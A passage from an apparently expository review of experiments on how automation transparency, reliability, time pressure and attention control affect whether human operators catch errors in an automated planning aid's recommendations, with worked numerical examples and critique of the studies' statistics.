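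Changes in the acceptance of right advice are easier to detect. Each student in the 2025 study saw 40 right plans and 10 wrong ones per display, and accepted about nine in ten of the right ones, which leaves less room for random variation. Chance alone would give the students' changes in that rate a standard deviation of only about 7 points. So even if a display raised both rates by the same number of points, researchers would be much more likely to find a significant rise in accepted right plans than in rejected wrong ones. Some of the difference between the two rates in this literature may come from how experimenters measure them.

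In the 2024 experiment, the correct rejection rate for all 131 students rose by one point. Based on the spread of scores on each display, the margin of error is at most about 5 points either way, even if students' scores on one display were unrelated to their scores on the other. The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 6. Acceptance of right advice rose by about 5 points, with a much smaller margin. These results make a large gain in error catching unlikely, but a modest gain or a small loss is still possible.

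Including more wrong plans would measure error catching more precisely, but it is hard to do without creating other problems. If the Recommender were less reliable, people might check it more carefully, and the experiment would no longer show how they treat a good aid. Adding missions at the same reliability would lengthen the sessions, and the 2025 experiments already took two and a half hours each. Recruiting more students is simpler but expensive, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. An experimenter who wants to show that a display leaves error catching unchanged should also decide in advance how large a change would still be too small to matter. If that limit is three points, a design like the 2024 one might need as many as 360 students to narrow the margin that far.

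## How the automation's reliability changes the result

Operators have less reason to check each plan when the aid is nearly always right than when it is often wrong. On the expected-value account, a fuller display should therefore help least with catching errors when the automation is most reliable, because operators stop making the comparison that would expose a mistake. This matters in practice because organisations want automation that is rarely wrong, but most experiments so far used an aid that was wrong at least a fifth of the time.

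The opposite prediction is also reasonable. Gegoff and colleagues expected that showing the calculation would help most where people tend to trust the aid too much, because operators could judge each plan by its own figures rather than by the aid's record. They noted that this assumes operators at least glance at the figures. Their 2023 experiment is the most direct test of the question.

### A Recommender that is right 65 or 90 per cent of the time

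The 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 missions of the vehicle-selection task in one of four groups of 48 or 49. Each group used either the medium or the high display, with a Recommender that was right on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. The researchers told the 65 per cent groups that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the 90 per cent groups that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. They did not give the exact figure, but participants could estimate it from feedback after every mission.

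A hit required participants to accept a correct plan and correctly judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Exact figures below are published, and those marked "about" are estimates from the published averages and test statistics.

| Display | Reliability | Hit rate (strict rule) | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65% | about 83% | about 67% |
| Medium | 90% | about 93% | 67% |
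| High | 65% | about 93% | 76% |
| High | 90% | about 95% | 65% |

With the medium display, participants were much worse at using correct advice when the Recommender was less reliable. With the high display, the drop was small and not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protects against disuse when an aid has a poor record. A likely reason is that only the high display lets participants confirm a doubtful score against the map without recalculating it.

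At 90 per cent reliability, the strict rule is less demanding than it looks, because the Recommender's information was accurate on 108 of the 120 missions. A participant who never looked at the display and always answered "accurate, Plan A" would have scored a hit on all 108 and missed only the missions with harmless errors, for a hit rate of at least 90 per cent. The high hit rates at that reliability are therefore weak evidence that participants were checking.

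The rejection of wrong plans is a better guide, and by this measure the high display did not help with the more reliable aid. With the high display, participants rejected 76 per cent of wrong plans when the aid was 65 per cent reliable. When it was 90 per cent reliable, they rejected 65 per cent, about the same as with the medium display. Gegoff and colleagues describe this as a failure to prevent the misuse that comes with reliable automation. But participants with the medium display rejected about two-thirds of wrong plans at either reliability, so there was no extra misuse for the high display to prevent. The rates are at least as consistent with the high display helping people catch errors when errors were common but not when they were rare, as the third position predicts.

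The statistical evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The test of whether the display's effect depended on reliability was not significant (p = .12), and the estimate had a wide margin of error. Judging by the published test, the effect would have had to differ by about 14 percentage points between the two reliabilities to reach significance, and the estimated difference was about 11. The evidence for the fall from 76 to 65 per cent comes from a separate comparison within the high-transparency groups. Its reported p value of .02 corresponds to a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about .04.

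Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) cite the experiment as showing that transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low. But the reported comparisons were between reliability levels, not between displays. At 65 per cent reliability, a rough calculation gives a p value of about .07 for the nine-point gap between the displays, just short of significance.

Differences between the missions cannot explain the result. Of the 120 missions, 90 were the same at both reliabilities, including whether the advice was right. When Gegoff and colleagues repeated their main analyses on those 90, they found the same effects or stronger ones. The Recommender's information was faulty on 42 missions at 65 per cent reliability and on 12 at 90 per cent. Those 12 were among the 42, and the other 30 were the missions that differed.

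Practice is harder to rule out as an explanation. Participants with the less reliable aid met three and a half times as many faulty missions, each followed by feedback, so they had more chances to learn what an error looks like on the graph. A missing storm symbol is easy to overlook the first time and perhaps obvious the tenth. People may therefore reject more errors from a poor aid because they are better at finding them, not because they look harder. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training everyone on the same number of errors before varying the aid's reliability. The result would affect practical advice, since operators who lack practice need training with deliberately faulty plans, while those who aren't looking for errors need a reason to do so.

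Participants trusted the more reliable Recommender more (3.14 against 2.30 on a five-point scale), which fits the idea that people check less because the aid is usually right. The high display did not raise trust at either reliability, and among participants with the 90 per cent aid, the share of errors rejected differed by only two points between the high and medium displays. Both results suggest that the detailed display did not reassure people into accepting bad plans.

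People can reject a smaller share of a more reliable aid's wrong plans and still accept fewer of them overall, because the aid makes fewer errors. If every faulty mission had produced a wrong plan, participants using the high display would have accepted about eight wrong plans per 100 missions from the 65 per cent aid and between three and four from the 90 per cent aid. They would have accepted as many from the 90 per cent aid only if they had caught fewer than one in six of its errors. An organisation should still prefer the more reliable aid, but it can't count on its operators to catch most of the remaining mistakes.

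Part of the effect of reliability in this experiment may also come from participants comparing the aid's accuracy with their own. Students in the 2024 experiment chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time without help, so a similar student would be more accurate than the 65 per cent aid but less accurate than the 90 per cent aid. Gegoff and colleagues gave participants only 20 unaided practice missions and no separate unaided session, and they suggest testing aids that are much better or worse than the people using them.

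### What the decision times show

Participants made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average with the high display and 18.0 with the medium one. They took 14.3 seconds with the more reliable aid (90 per cent) and 17.2 with the less reliable one. The effect of the display did not depend significantly on reliability, so the fastest group had both the high display and the more reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues interpret this group's speed, together with the lower rejection rate, as a sign that it scrutinised the display less.

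The times alone can't establish that, because participants save time both when a display makes checking easier and when they skip the check. In the storm example, a participant who compares "+10" with "+14" finishes sooner than one who redoes the sum, and a participant who looks at neither number finishes sooner still.

The average time for correct decisions can also change when people's behaviour doesn't. If most faulty missions produced wrong plans, roughly three in ten correct decisions were rejections at 65 per cent reliability, and fewer than one in ten at 90 per cent. If rejecting a plan always took 20 seconds and accepting one took 12, the average would fall by about two seconds because there were fewer plans to reject. The repeated analysis avoids this problem because the 90 shared missions had the same mixture of right and wrong advice. People with the more reliable aid still decided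 faster on those missions.

The experiment measured time only for correct decisions, so the average doesn't show how long people spent on wrong plans they accepted. If they accepted those plans after five or six seconds, they probably didn't check. If they took as long as they did on the wrong plans they caught, they probably checked but missed the mistake, and a clearer display might help.

### Swarms, squad robots and snowstorms

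Gegoff and colleagues knew of two earlier experiments that had varied both reliability and transparency. In one, *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 people performed tasks with a simulated swarm of uncrewed vehicles that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, with or without transparency. According to Gegoff and colleagues, participants accepted more right advice and more wrong advice from the more reliable swarm, and more often accepted its advice without verifying it. The last finding supports an inference from the vehicle experiment, that people check less when the automation is more reliable.

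Transparency made participants' use of the swarm's advice more accurate, to a similar extent at both reliabilities. This differs from the pattern in the vehicle task, but 32 people are too few to show that two effects are the same size. Measuring how much an effect changes between two conditions takes about four times as many people as measuring an average effect of the same size. The studies also made different comparisons. Hussein and colleagues compared transparency with no transparency, while Gegoff and colleagues compared a full account of the calculation with a display that already showed scores. Adding some transparency where there was none may help at any reliability, while adding the full calculation to the scores may help only when people are looking for mistakes.

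Hussein and colleagues also found that trust was associated with fewer correct rejections when it came from the swarm's reliability, and with more when it came from transparency. They conclude that transparency is necessary if humans are to stay involved in the decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. The finding suggests that designers cannot tell a good display from a bad one by measuring trust alone, since trust rises in both cases. But it is a correlation, and the firm advice about highly reliable swarms is hard to reconcile with the vehicle experiment, where adding the calculation did not improve error catching at 90 per cent reliability.

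The other experiment used the small robot that travels with an infantry squad. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, had participants watch a simulated squad move through a training course while looking for targets. The robot was right either 67 per cent of the time or always. Neither its reliability nor its transparency affected how well participants detected targets, their workload or their awareness of the situation. Participants rated the robot but did not accept or reject its plans, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught its errors.

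According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants who saw the robot make a mistake kept rating it as less reliable even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings recovered slowly, and they stayed less sure of their own assessments for the rest of the session. Greater transparency did not prevent this, and it raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

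The expected-value rule depends on the operator's estimate of how often the advice is wrong, and the last memorable failure may affect that estimate more than the true error rate does. An operator might therefore check a good aid closely for some time after one obvious mistake. The mistakes in this experiment were easy to see because the soldiers around the robot always responded correctly. In the field, an operator may not learn for days, if ever, that an accepted plan was wrong, so undetected errors would look like successes.

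Two smaller studies also found effects on trust. Short describes one by Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in which participants worked with a simulated coffee factory whose automation was right 65 or 95 per cent of the time. Showing more text about how the system worked strengthened the effect of reliability on trust. *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019) tested every combination of two reliability levels and three transparency levels in a simulated military intelligence task. Higher reliability raised reported trust and transparency did not, but neither changed how often or how soon participants handed tasks to the automation, so reported trust does not always predict how people use an aid. Participants preferred to keep control even when that meant running out of time.

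Short's own two experiments tested reliability in a decision that needs no military knowledge. Students advised a school on whether to close, and the rule was to close if at least six inches of snow would fall. An automated forecast, right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, predicted the snowfall. In half of the 20 trials, the students also saw the data behind the forecast: icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map with the wind direction.

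In the first experiment, with 208 students, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so nobody could find a mistake by checking. Students were less accurate when they saw the data, at both levels of reliability. They seem to have doubted the forecast because of icons that gave them no reason to. Overruling the forecast without real evidence against it would be wrong about 70% of the time with the less reliable forecast and about 90% with the more reliable one, so unfounded doubt causes more errors as the automation improves.

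Nevertheless, 55 per cent of the students thought the forecasts with the data had been more accurate, while 26 per cent correctly said the two kinds were equally accurate. This supports the credibility argument about what people believe, but the belief did not reliably make the students more willing to follow the forecast.

In the second experiment, with 163 students, the data matched the snow that fell, so students could spot a wrong forecast by comparing it with the data. Across the two experiments, Short reports trends suggesting that transparency helps most when reliability is lower. This agrees with the vehicle task, but the evidence is slight because each block had ten forecasts, and at 90 per cent reliability only one was wrong.

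### When the automation signals how reliable it is on each case

Reliability also varies from case to case, and if an aid flagged the cases where it was likely to be wrong, operators could save their checks for those. The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the "highly confident" and "somewhat confident" labels described in the section on credibility. Participants rejected 64 per cent of wrong advice labelled "highly confident" and 74 per cent of wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident".

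Under the lower reliability label, participants knew that the aid was wrong about four times in ten, but seeing its calculations did not help them catch more of its errors. They rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice with the low-transparency display and 75 per cent with the high-transparency one. The researchers had expected the lower label to make people consult the display, so that the fuller display would help most on the missions where errors were likely.

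That result is hard to explain if people miss errors only because they lack reasons to check. It also contrasts with the 2023 experiment, where participants with a 65 per cent reliable aid caught more errors with the fuller display, if the nine-point gap is real. Differences between the two tasks may explain the contrast. The 2023 participants had 60 seconds for each mission instead of 25, and they had to judge the Recommender's information every time, which required them to inspect the figures. A display that shows the calculation may help people catch errors when they have time to examine it and are explicitly told to do so.

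Participants made correct decisions faster under the high-reliability label than under the lower one, by about 1.4 seconds with the low-transparency display and 2.0 seconds with the high-transparency one. (Two cells of the published table seem to be swapped, so these figures use the order that matches the table's averages.) The difference between those two speed gains was not quite significant (p = .07), but the labels' effect on perceived workload was significantly larger with the high-transparency display. But participants who saw labels were no faster overall than those who didn't, and they reported no lower workload. The labels seem to have shifted effort between missions without reducing the total.

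The next table compares the participants' overall accuracy, calculated from the published rates, with the accuracy of someone who accepted every recommendation. The difference shows how much the participants' judgement contributed.

| Label | Accepting everything | Participants, low transparency | Participants, high transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 81% | 83% |

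Under the lower reliability label, participants outperformed the Recommender by more than 20 points. Under the high label, they did no better than if they had always clicked Plan A. They caught roughly two-thirds of the errors but rejected enough correct plans to cancel the gain.

Catching more errors can therefore mean being right less often. For participants with the high display under the high label, the formula for the best response bias gives a c of about −1.1, but their average was −0.57. At −1.1, they would have accepted about 98 per cent of right advice and rejected only about 47 per cent of wrong advice. Operators who maximise their score with a 90 per cent reliable aid would therefore accept more than half of its errors. An organisation that can't accept so many bad plans should tell its operators to disagree with the aid more often.

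The labels made no overall difference to accuracy. Participants who saw them rejected 72 per cent of wrong advice, those who didn't rejected 73 per cent, and the two groups had almost identical sensitivity. The two labels appeared equally often, so the extra caution under one and the extra agreement under the other balanced out.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to make decisions about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence on each case followed its wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right just 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. If advice is right 60 per cent of the time, rejecting all of it would be wrong more often than not, so the operator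 still has to find out which of the doubtful plans are bad.

### Warnings and instructions to check

A designer can also warn operators about a system as a whole. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, had 271 US naval aviation trainees supervise several uncrewed aircraft for 42 minutes with three automated systems of different reliability. The researchers did not tell the trainees that the reliabilities differed, but halfway through they warned them that the least reliable system might falter. After the warning, performance improved with that system but worsened with one of the others, and overall performance did not improve. The trainees may have shifted attention to the suspect system from elsewhere. Devlin and colleagues advise designers to consider how a warning about one system affects the use of the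 others.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used the Western Australian vehicle task to test prompts tailored to each participant's trust. Participants used both low- and high-transparency displays to decide whether to agree with the Recommender. When a participant in the feedback group showed inappropriate trust, a message told them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. With the high-transparency display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and gave better workload, trust and usability ratings. The feedback did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of the high-transparency display.

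The 2024 results raised the possibility that people's greater readiness to agree was hiding an improvement in their ability to catch errors. If so, prompting people to be more careful should have increased the benefit of transparency. It did not, which slightly favours the other explanation, that the display mainly helps people confirm correct plans. The test is indirect, because participants can read an instruction to be careful without becoming more careful.

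The expected-value rule would also predict this result if the message changed only the wording on the screen. An instruction to check doesn't make checking quicker, a missed hazard easier to spot, or a mistake more serious. Operators who had already decided that a check wasn't worth the effort would need one of those things to change before they had a new reason to check.

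## Time pressure, second tasks and limited attention

Operators often have little time to check a plan. Showing the agent's reasoning could help most when they are in a hurry, because comparing two numbers, as in the storm example, is quicker than solving the mission from scratch.

The opposite prediction is that operators in a hurry won't read the extra material. An operator with a few seconds left may notice the green border around Plan A's bar but not read the numbers above it. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, note that showing how automation works may raise the operator's workload. They propose tracking any increase with a measure of processing efficiency, which they demonstrate on data from a single participant.

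Fuller displays seem to make people faster on average. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a medium-sized gain in speed. Van de Merwe and colleagues also cite some evidence that transparency shortens the time people need to evaluate plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission. But averages like these come mostly from cases where the advice is right. In Chan's ship-identification experiment, participants who could see the agent's reasons took about seven seconds longer to reject wrong advice. If that is typical, deadlines will do the most harm on missions where the operator needs to overrule the software.

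### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested the two predictions with the vehicle-selection task. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation. In the group's other 2024 experiment, which had a 25-second limit, students took about 14 seconds on average to choose correctly without the aid and 11 or 12 seconds with it, so the 12-second limit gives many people less time than they would otherwise use.

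Participants used the advice less accurately under the shorter limit and reported a higher workload. The high-transparency display improved accuracy and raised trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. The next table uses invented accuracy figures to explain this result. In all three cases, time pressure lowers accuracy with the plain display by eight points.

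| | Display saves time | Nobody reads it in a hurry | Display helps equally at both speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display, 25 seconds | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Fuller display, 25 seconds | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Plain display, 12 seconds | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Fuller display, 12 seconds | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| Cost of hurrying, fuller display | 4 points | 12 points | 8 points |

Tatasciore and Loft's result looks most like the pattern in the third column, because they did not find the pattern in the first and transparency still helped overall. However, an experiment would need many participants to distinguish the third pattern from a benefit that shrinks somewhat under time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information.

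The fuller display was still better than the plain one, but an organisation can't use it to make up for giving operators less time. In the third column, operators with the fuller display and 12 seconds did worse than operators with the plain display and 25 seconds.

Accuracy of use covers both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, summarise the experiment as showing that people detected fewer of the automation's errors under high time pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled this experiment with five others and found that the gain from transparency came from people accepting more right advice. Most likely, people accepted more wrong plans under the shorter time limit, and the fuller display did little to prevent this.

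Some of the lost accuracy may come from missed deadlines rather than trust in the automation. The group's other 2024 experiment counted running out of time as an error. If a 12-second limit works the same way, it penalises operators who are still looking for a mistake, because they take longer than those who have agreed. Scoring missed deadlines separately from wrong acceptances would show how much each contributes to the lost accuracy. An operator who runs out of time has at least not approved a bad plan, though in some missions doing nothing is just as harmful.

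### What hurry does when no reasoning is shown

Studies of how people under time pressure use automated advice that comes without reasons provide a baseline for judging what a display of reasoning adds. Most of these studies use visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered image. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid.

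Relying more on an aid can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. The follow-up experiment suggests this benefit appears only when the target is hard to find.

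In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had participants look for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other. Participants had to move the mouse over the image to see it, so the researchers could record how much of it they had looked at before deciding. The researchers also measured how well participants did.

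The results were similar in both experiments. Time pressure made people worse at telling whether a target was present when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. They searched less under time pressure, and less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. People working with the aid still always did worse than the aid alone.

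It would be easy to conclude that a good aid protects people from time pressure. But performance can hold steady while people catch far fewer of the aid's mistakes. Suppose that on some cases a person simply follows the aid, and on the rest they work out the answer themselves and ignore it. Being in a hurry makes them follow it more often and makes their own answers less accurate. The figures in this table are invented:

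| | Plenty of time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the person just follows the aid | 40% | 70% |
| Person's own accuracy on the other cases | 85% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy if the aid is right 95% of the time | 89% | 89% |
| Overall accuracy if the aid is right 75% of the time | 81% | 75% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51% | 22.5% |

With the better aid, overall accuracy stays at 89 per cent, but the person rejects less than half as much of its wrong advice as before. With an aid that is right three times in four, as the Recommender was in the group's other 2024 experiment, the same change in behaviour lowers overall accuracy by six percentage points. This may be why time pressure lowered accuracy in the vehicle task but not in the medical one.

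An experiment with a less accurate aid fits this explanation. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then searched it through a movable window that showed about 6 per cent of it at a time. Everyone had an aid on half of the 240 trials. It was right 85 per cent of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in each block of 60 bags. The group with less time detected weapons less accurately. On average, participants did worse with the aid, because it was not accurate enough to improve on their own work.

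But the evidence for highly reliable aids is mixed. In an earlier study, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had participants screen luggage images alone, with a highly reliable aid or with an unreliable one, in as little as 4.5 seconds per image. According to Salatino and colleagues, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid, and participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations.

*Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, reports an experiment in which AI advice improved overall performance but produced an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, meaning cases where wrong advice led people to overturn a correct evaluation. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make them more severe, because people relied more heavily on the bad advice and their performance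 dropped further.

### Why a hurried check misses errors

The luggage experiment also gives a clue about what hurried operators skip. Rieger and colleagues tested a model in which people examine items one at a time and stop when they find the target. Someone who finds a gun can stop at once, but someone looking at a safe bag has to look everywhere to be sure. A short deadline should therefore cut the search mainly on safe bags, and those were the bags on which participants uncovered less of the image when time was short.

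Checking a plan is a similar search, with the Recommender's mistake as the target. An operator who finds a wrong storm value can stop, but one who finds no mistake has to compare every relevant hazard to know that the figures are sound. Someone who runs out of time after checking two of three hazards has seen only matching numbers and will probably accept the plan.

As an invented example, suppose an operator takes 5 seconds to read the proposal and the weights, and then 3 seconds to compare each hazard on the graph with the map. A full check of three relevant hazards takes 14 seconds, so the operator finds every error under a 25-second limit. Under a 12-second limit, the operator has time for only two comparisons, so if one of the three values is wrong, they find it two times in three. With the plain display, the operator has to solve the mission from scratch, which takes 20 seconds. They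 still find every error under the 25-second limit, but none under the 12-second limit.

On these assumptions, time pressure should lower the share of errors found from 100 to 67 per cent with the fuller display, and from 100 per cent to zero without it. Tatasciore and Loft found no such protection against time pressure. Perhaps each comparison takes much longer than 3 seconds, particularly for students who learned the display that day. Or perhaps hurried participants use the graph only as a quick summary of the two vehicles, which would help them accept correct plans at both speeds without helping them find mistakes.

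### A second task

A deadline limits the total time for a decision, while a second task takes the operator's attention away partway through it, which is closer to what happens when one person manages several vehicles and also answers messages. In a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft of the Western Australian group, participants did the vehicle task alongside another task that had no automated help. Transparency did not appear to make up for the accuracy that people lost by doing both. Tatasciore and colleagues attribute this and the result on time pressure to participants not making the best use of the transparency information when checking the advice.

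On the expected-value account, an operator checks a recommendation when p × q × L is greater than k, where p is the believed chance of an error, q is the chance of spotting it, L is the loss if it is missed, and k is the burden of checking. Suppose the Recommender is wrong a quarter of the time, the operator knows this, and L is 100. With the plain display, q is 0.7, so the expected benefit of checking is 0.25 × 0.7 × 100 = 17.5. The effort of checking is 10, so an operator with nothing else to do will check. If a second task is waiting, looking away from it adds another 10, which raises k to 20, and the operator stops checking.

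With the fuller display, q rises to 0.9, so a check is worth 22.5. The check also takes half as long, which halves both costs and brings their total down to 10. Operators should therefore keep checking while doing the second task, and the fuller display should protect against that task's effects. A supporter of the account could explain why it doesn't by saying that the display reassures people. But operators would then have to believe that the Recommender was wrong less than about 11 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 25. It seems unlikely that they would keep making such a large mistake if they got feedback after every mission.

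A more plausible explanation is that the second task makes each check less reliable. To use the graph, an operator has to remember "+10" while finding the storm on the map. A radio message that arrives between the two glances can make the operator forget the number and have to start again or give up. If interruptions cut q from 0.9 to 0.35, the check is worth only 8.75, which is too little to justify making it. The experimenters could test this by putting the map's value beside the graph's value, so that operators had nothing to remember. If that restored the benefit of transparency during a second task, memory was the problem.

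### People who can keep their attention on the display

If limited attention restricts how well operators use a fuller display, people with better attention control should gain more from it. Attention control is the ability to stay focused on information relevant to a task and disengage from the rest. Psychologists commonly test it with short tasks in which the obvious response is wrong, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

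*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants did a vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Greater transparency led people with higher attention control to use the advice more accurately, but did not benefit people with lower attention control. Tatasciore and colleagues mention a similar pattern in then-unpublished data from their group, which may well be from the same experiment.

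Catching errors on the vehicle display depends heavily on this ability, because the check that exposes an error uses only a few of the items on the screen, and the most conspicuous items, such as the green border, don't help with it.

The finding also means that averages in this literature can hide differences between operators. Suppose that half the operators gain ten points of accuracy from a fuller display and the other half gain nothing. The average gain is five points, about what the students in the group's other 2024 experiment achieved. An organisation that introduced the display because of that average would see no improvement in half of its operators. It might respond by selecting or training operators, as the paper that reported the finding suggests, or by designing a display that gives them less to filter out.

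Researchers can't randomly assign people to have good attention control, so the people who gained may have differed in other ways, such as being quicker at mental arithmetic or more willing to make an effort. The gain was in how accurately they used the advice overall, and in the group's pooled experiments such gains came mainly from accepting more right plans. The result is therefore weak evidence that attentive people rejected more wrong ones. Supporters of the third position would expect them to, since attentive people are the most likely to make the comparison that reveals a mistake.

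The effect of attention control is also a little hard to reconcile with the time-pressure result. If people with less attention to spare get nothing from the fuller display, then a short deadline should have reduced its benefit by leaving everyone with less attention. An experiment that tested people with high and low attention control under both deadlines could show whether high scorers under the short deadline behave like low scorers under the long one. Time pressure and low attention control may work differently, since a person can lack the time to look at the right figures or can have the time and look at the wrong ones.

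### Quicker checking or less of it

Faster decisions with a fuller display, such as the 13.5 seconds against 18.0 in the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, could come from quicker checking or from less of it. A simple way to describe the difference is

decision time = fixed time + number of comparisons × time per comparison

Suppose that the fixed time is 6 seconds and that participants with the medium display made three 4-second comparisons, for a total of 18 seconds. With the high display, the total could have fallen to 13.5 seconds because each comparison took only 2.5 seconds, in which case participants would still have found every error. It could also have fallen because they made fewer than two 4-second comparisons on average, in which case they would have found only about five in eight errors. The average time would be the same in both cases, but participants would be reliable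 only in the first.

Other results from the same task are inconclusive. In the second 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the high display saved no time in the first block of 50 missions, but in the third block students decided faster with it than with the low display (standardised effect 0.66). Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may need practice to find shortcuts in the information. Some shortcuts would be good, such as comparing only the hazards that affect the heaviest capability, but looking for the green border would be a bad one. Correct rejections did not improve reliably with practice, which we would expect if at least some of the shortcuts were bad.

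People may also save time by trusting the software's figures without checking them. In a 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues withheld some recommendations, and more information made people faster on average across missions with and without a recommendation. When there is no recommendation, people can't save time by agreeing with it, but they can by reading the figures off the graph without comparing them with the map. Participants were also worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate when it came with a recommendation, even though decisions became faster and more accurate. That judgment is a closer measure of error catching than decision time is.

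Having participants uncover the map's values one at a time, much as Rieger and colleagues did with their images, would help show whether the display makes checking quicker or makes participants check less. If checking is quicker, they should uncover as many values as before but spend less time on each. If they check less, they should uncover fewer values, especially on missions where they accept wrong advice.

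Experimenters could also learn a lot without tracking anything, by testing more deadlines. An experiment with two time limits shows only that people do worse with less time. With limits of, say, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 25 seconds, they could plot the share of wrong plans that people reject against the time allowed. If the fuller display makes checking quicker, its curve should rise earlier, and the plain display's curve should catch up once everyone has enough time. If it makes people check less, its curve should level off below the plain display's, because people who have decided not to check don't use the extra seconds. This would take many missions, since each point on the curve depends on the small number of wrong recommendations at that deadline.

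### How far twelve seconds stands for a military crew

A 12-second limit can be realistic. *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, a paper from the US policy group ARI, notes that some air-defence systems already give their human supervisors very little time. It proposes a default minimum of five seconds for human review of lethal decisions that are not time-critical. The vehicle experiment suggests that this minimum is low, since students choosing between two vehicles on three measures already made more mistakes with 12 seconds than with 25.

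The length of a time limit matters less than how it compares with the time the task needs. Students needed about 14 seconds to choose correctly without help, so a 12-second limit gave them around 85 per cent of their usual time. A crew with two and a half minutes for an assessment that normally takes three is under about the same pressure. The pressure may be much lower for a crew with 12 seconds to confirm something they have been watching for an hour, because they have already done most of the work.

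A fixed limit also differs from most real deadlines, because every mission in the experiment gets the same time, however hard it is. Real operators with a queue of decisions can approve the easy ones in a few seconds and spend longer on a doubtful one, or ask a colleague to look at it. That freedom could make transparency more useful than it appears in the laboratory, if the display helps operators see which plans need more time. It could also make things worse, because an operator with a long queue has a reason to approve every plan that looks tidy. Experiments with a fixed limit can't show either effect.

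Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. As simulated drone operators, the participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch an attack, with or without an AI recommendation. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but the only effect they report on the decisions is that of the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent where there was a moral conflict.

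The clear-cut cases were evidently easy even in 4 seconds, so time pressure and the AI could do little harm there. The conflicted cases had no single right answer, so no choice in them could count as accepting bad advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether trained military personnel catch more or fewer errors when rushed. Participants did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions with 4 seconds than with 15 (about 2.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100), and about 6 points less responsible with the AI than without it. If feeling less responsible makes operators see less to lose from a wrong plan, a short deadline would reduce their motive to check it as well as their time to do so, but the experiment didn't measure checking.

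## What a display must show for an error to be visible

Extra time helps an operator catch a bad plan only if they have information that contradicts it. They have to compare the agent's account with something that doesn't depend on it, such as a commander's message, a map, a second sensor or their own knowledge of the area. If everything on the screen comes from the agent, a careful operator can confirm that the plan follows from the figures, but not that the figures are right.

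An invented example shows how much independence matters. A Recommender is right three times in four. The map agrees with its graph on 95 per cent of missions where the advice is right and on 10 per cent where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, an operator who finds that the two agree should put the odds that the advice is right at

3 × 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 28.5 to 1

which is a probability of about 97 per cent. Now suppose that half of the Recommender's errors come from a faulty weather feed that also supplies the map. On those missions the map and the graph always agree, so they agree on 55 per cent of all missions with wrong advice (half of 100 per cent plus half of 10). The odds are then only

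3 × 0.95 ÷ 0.55 = 5.2 to 1

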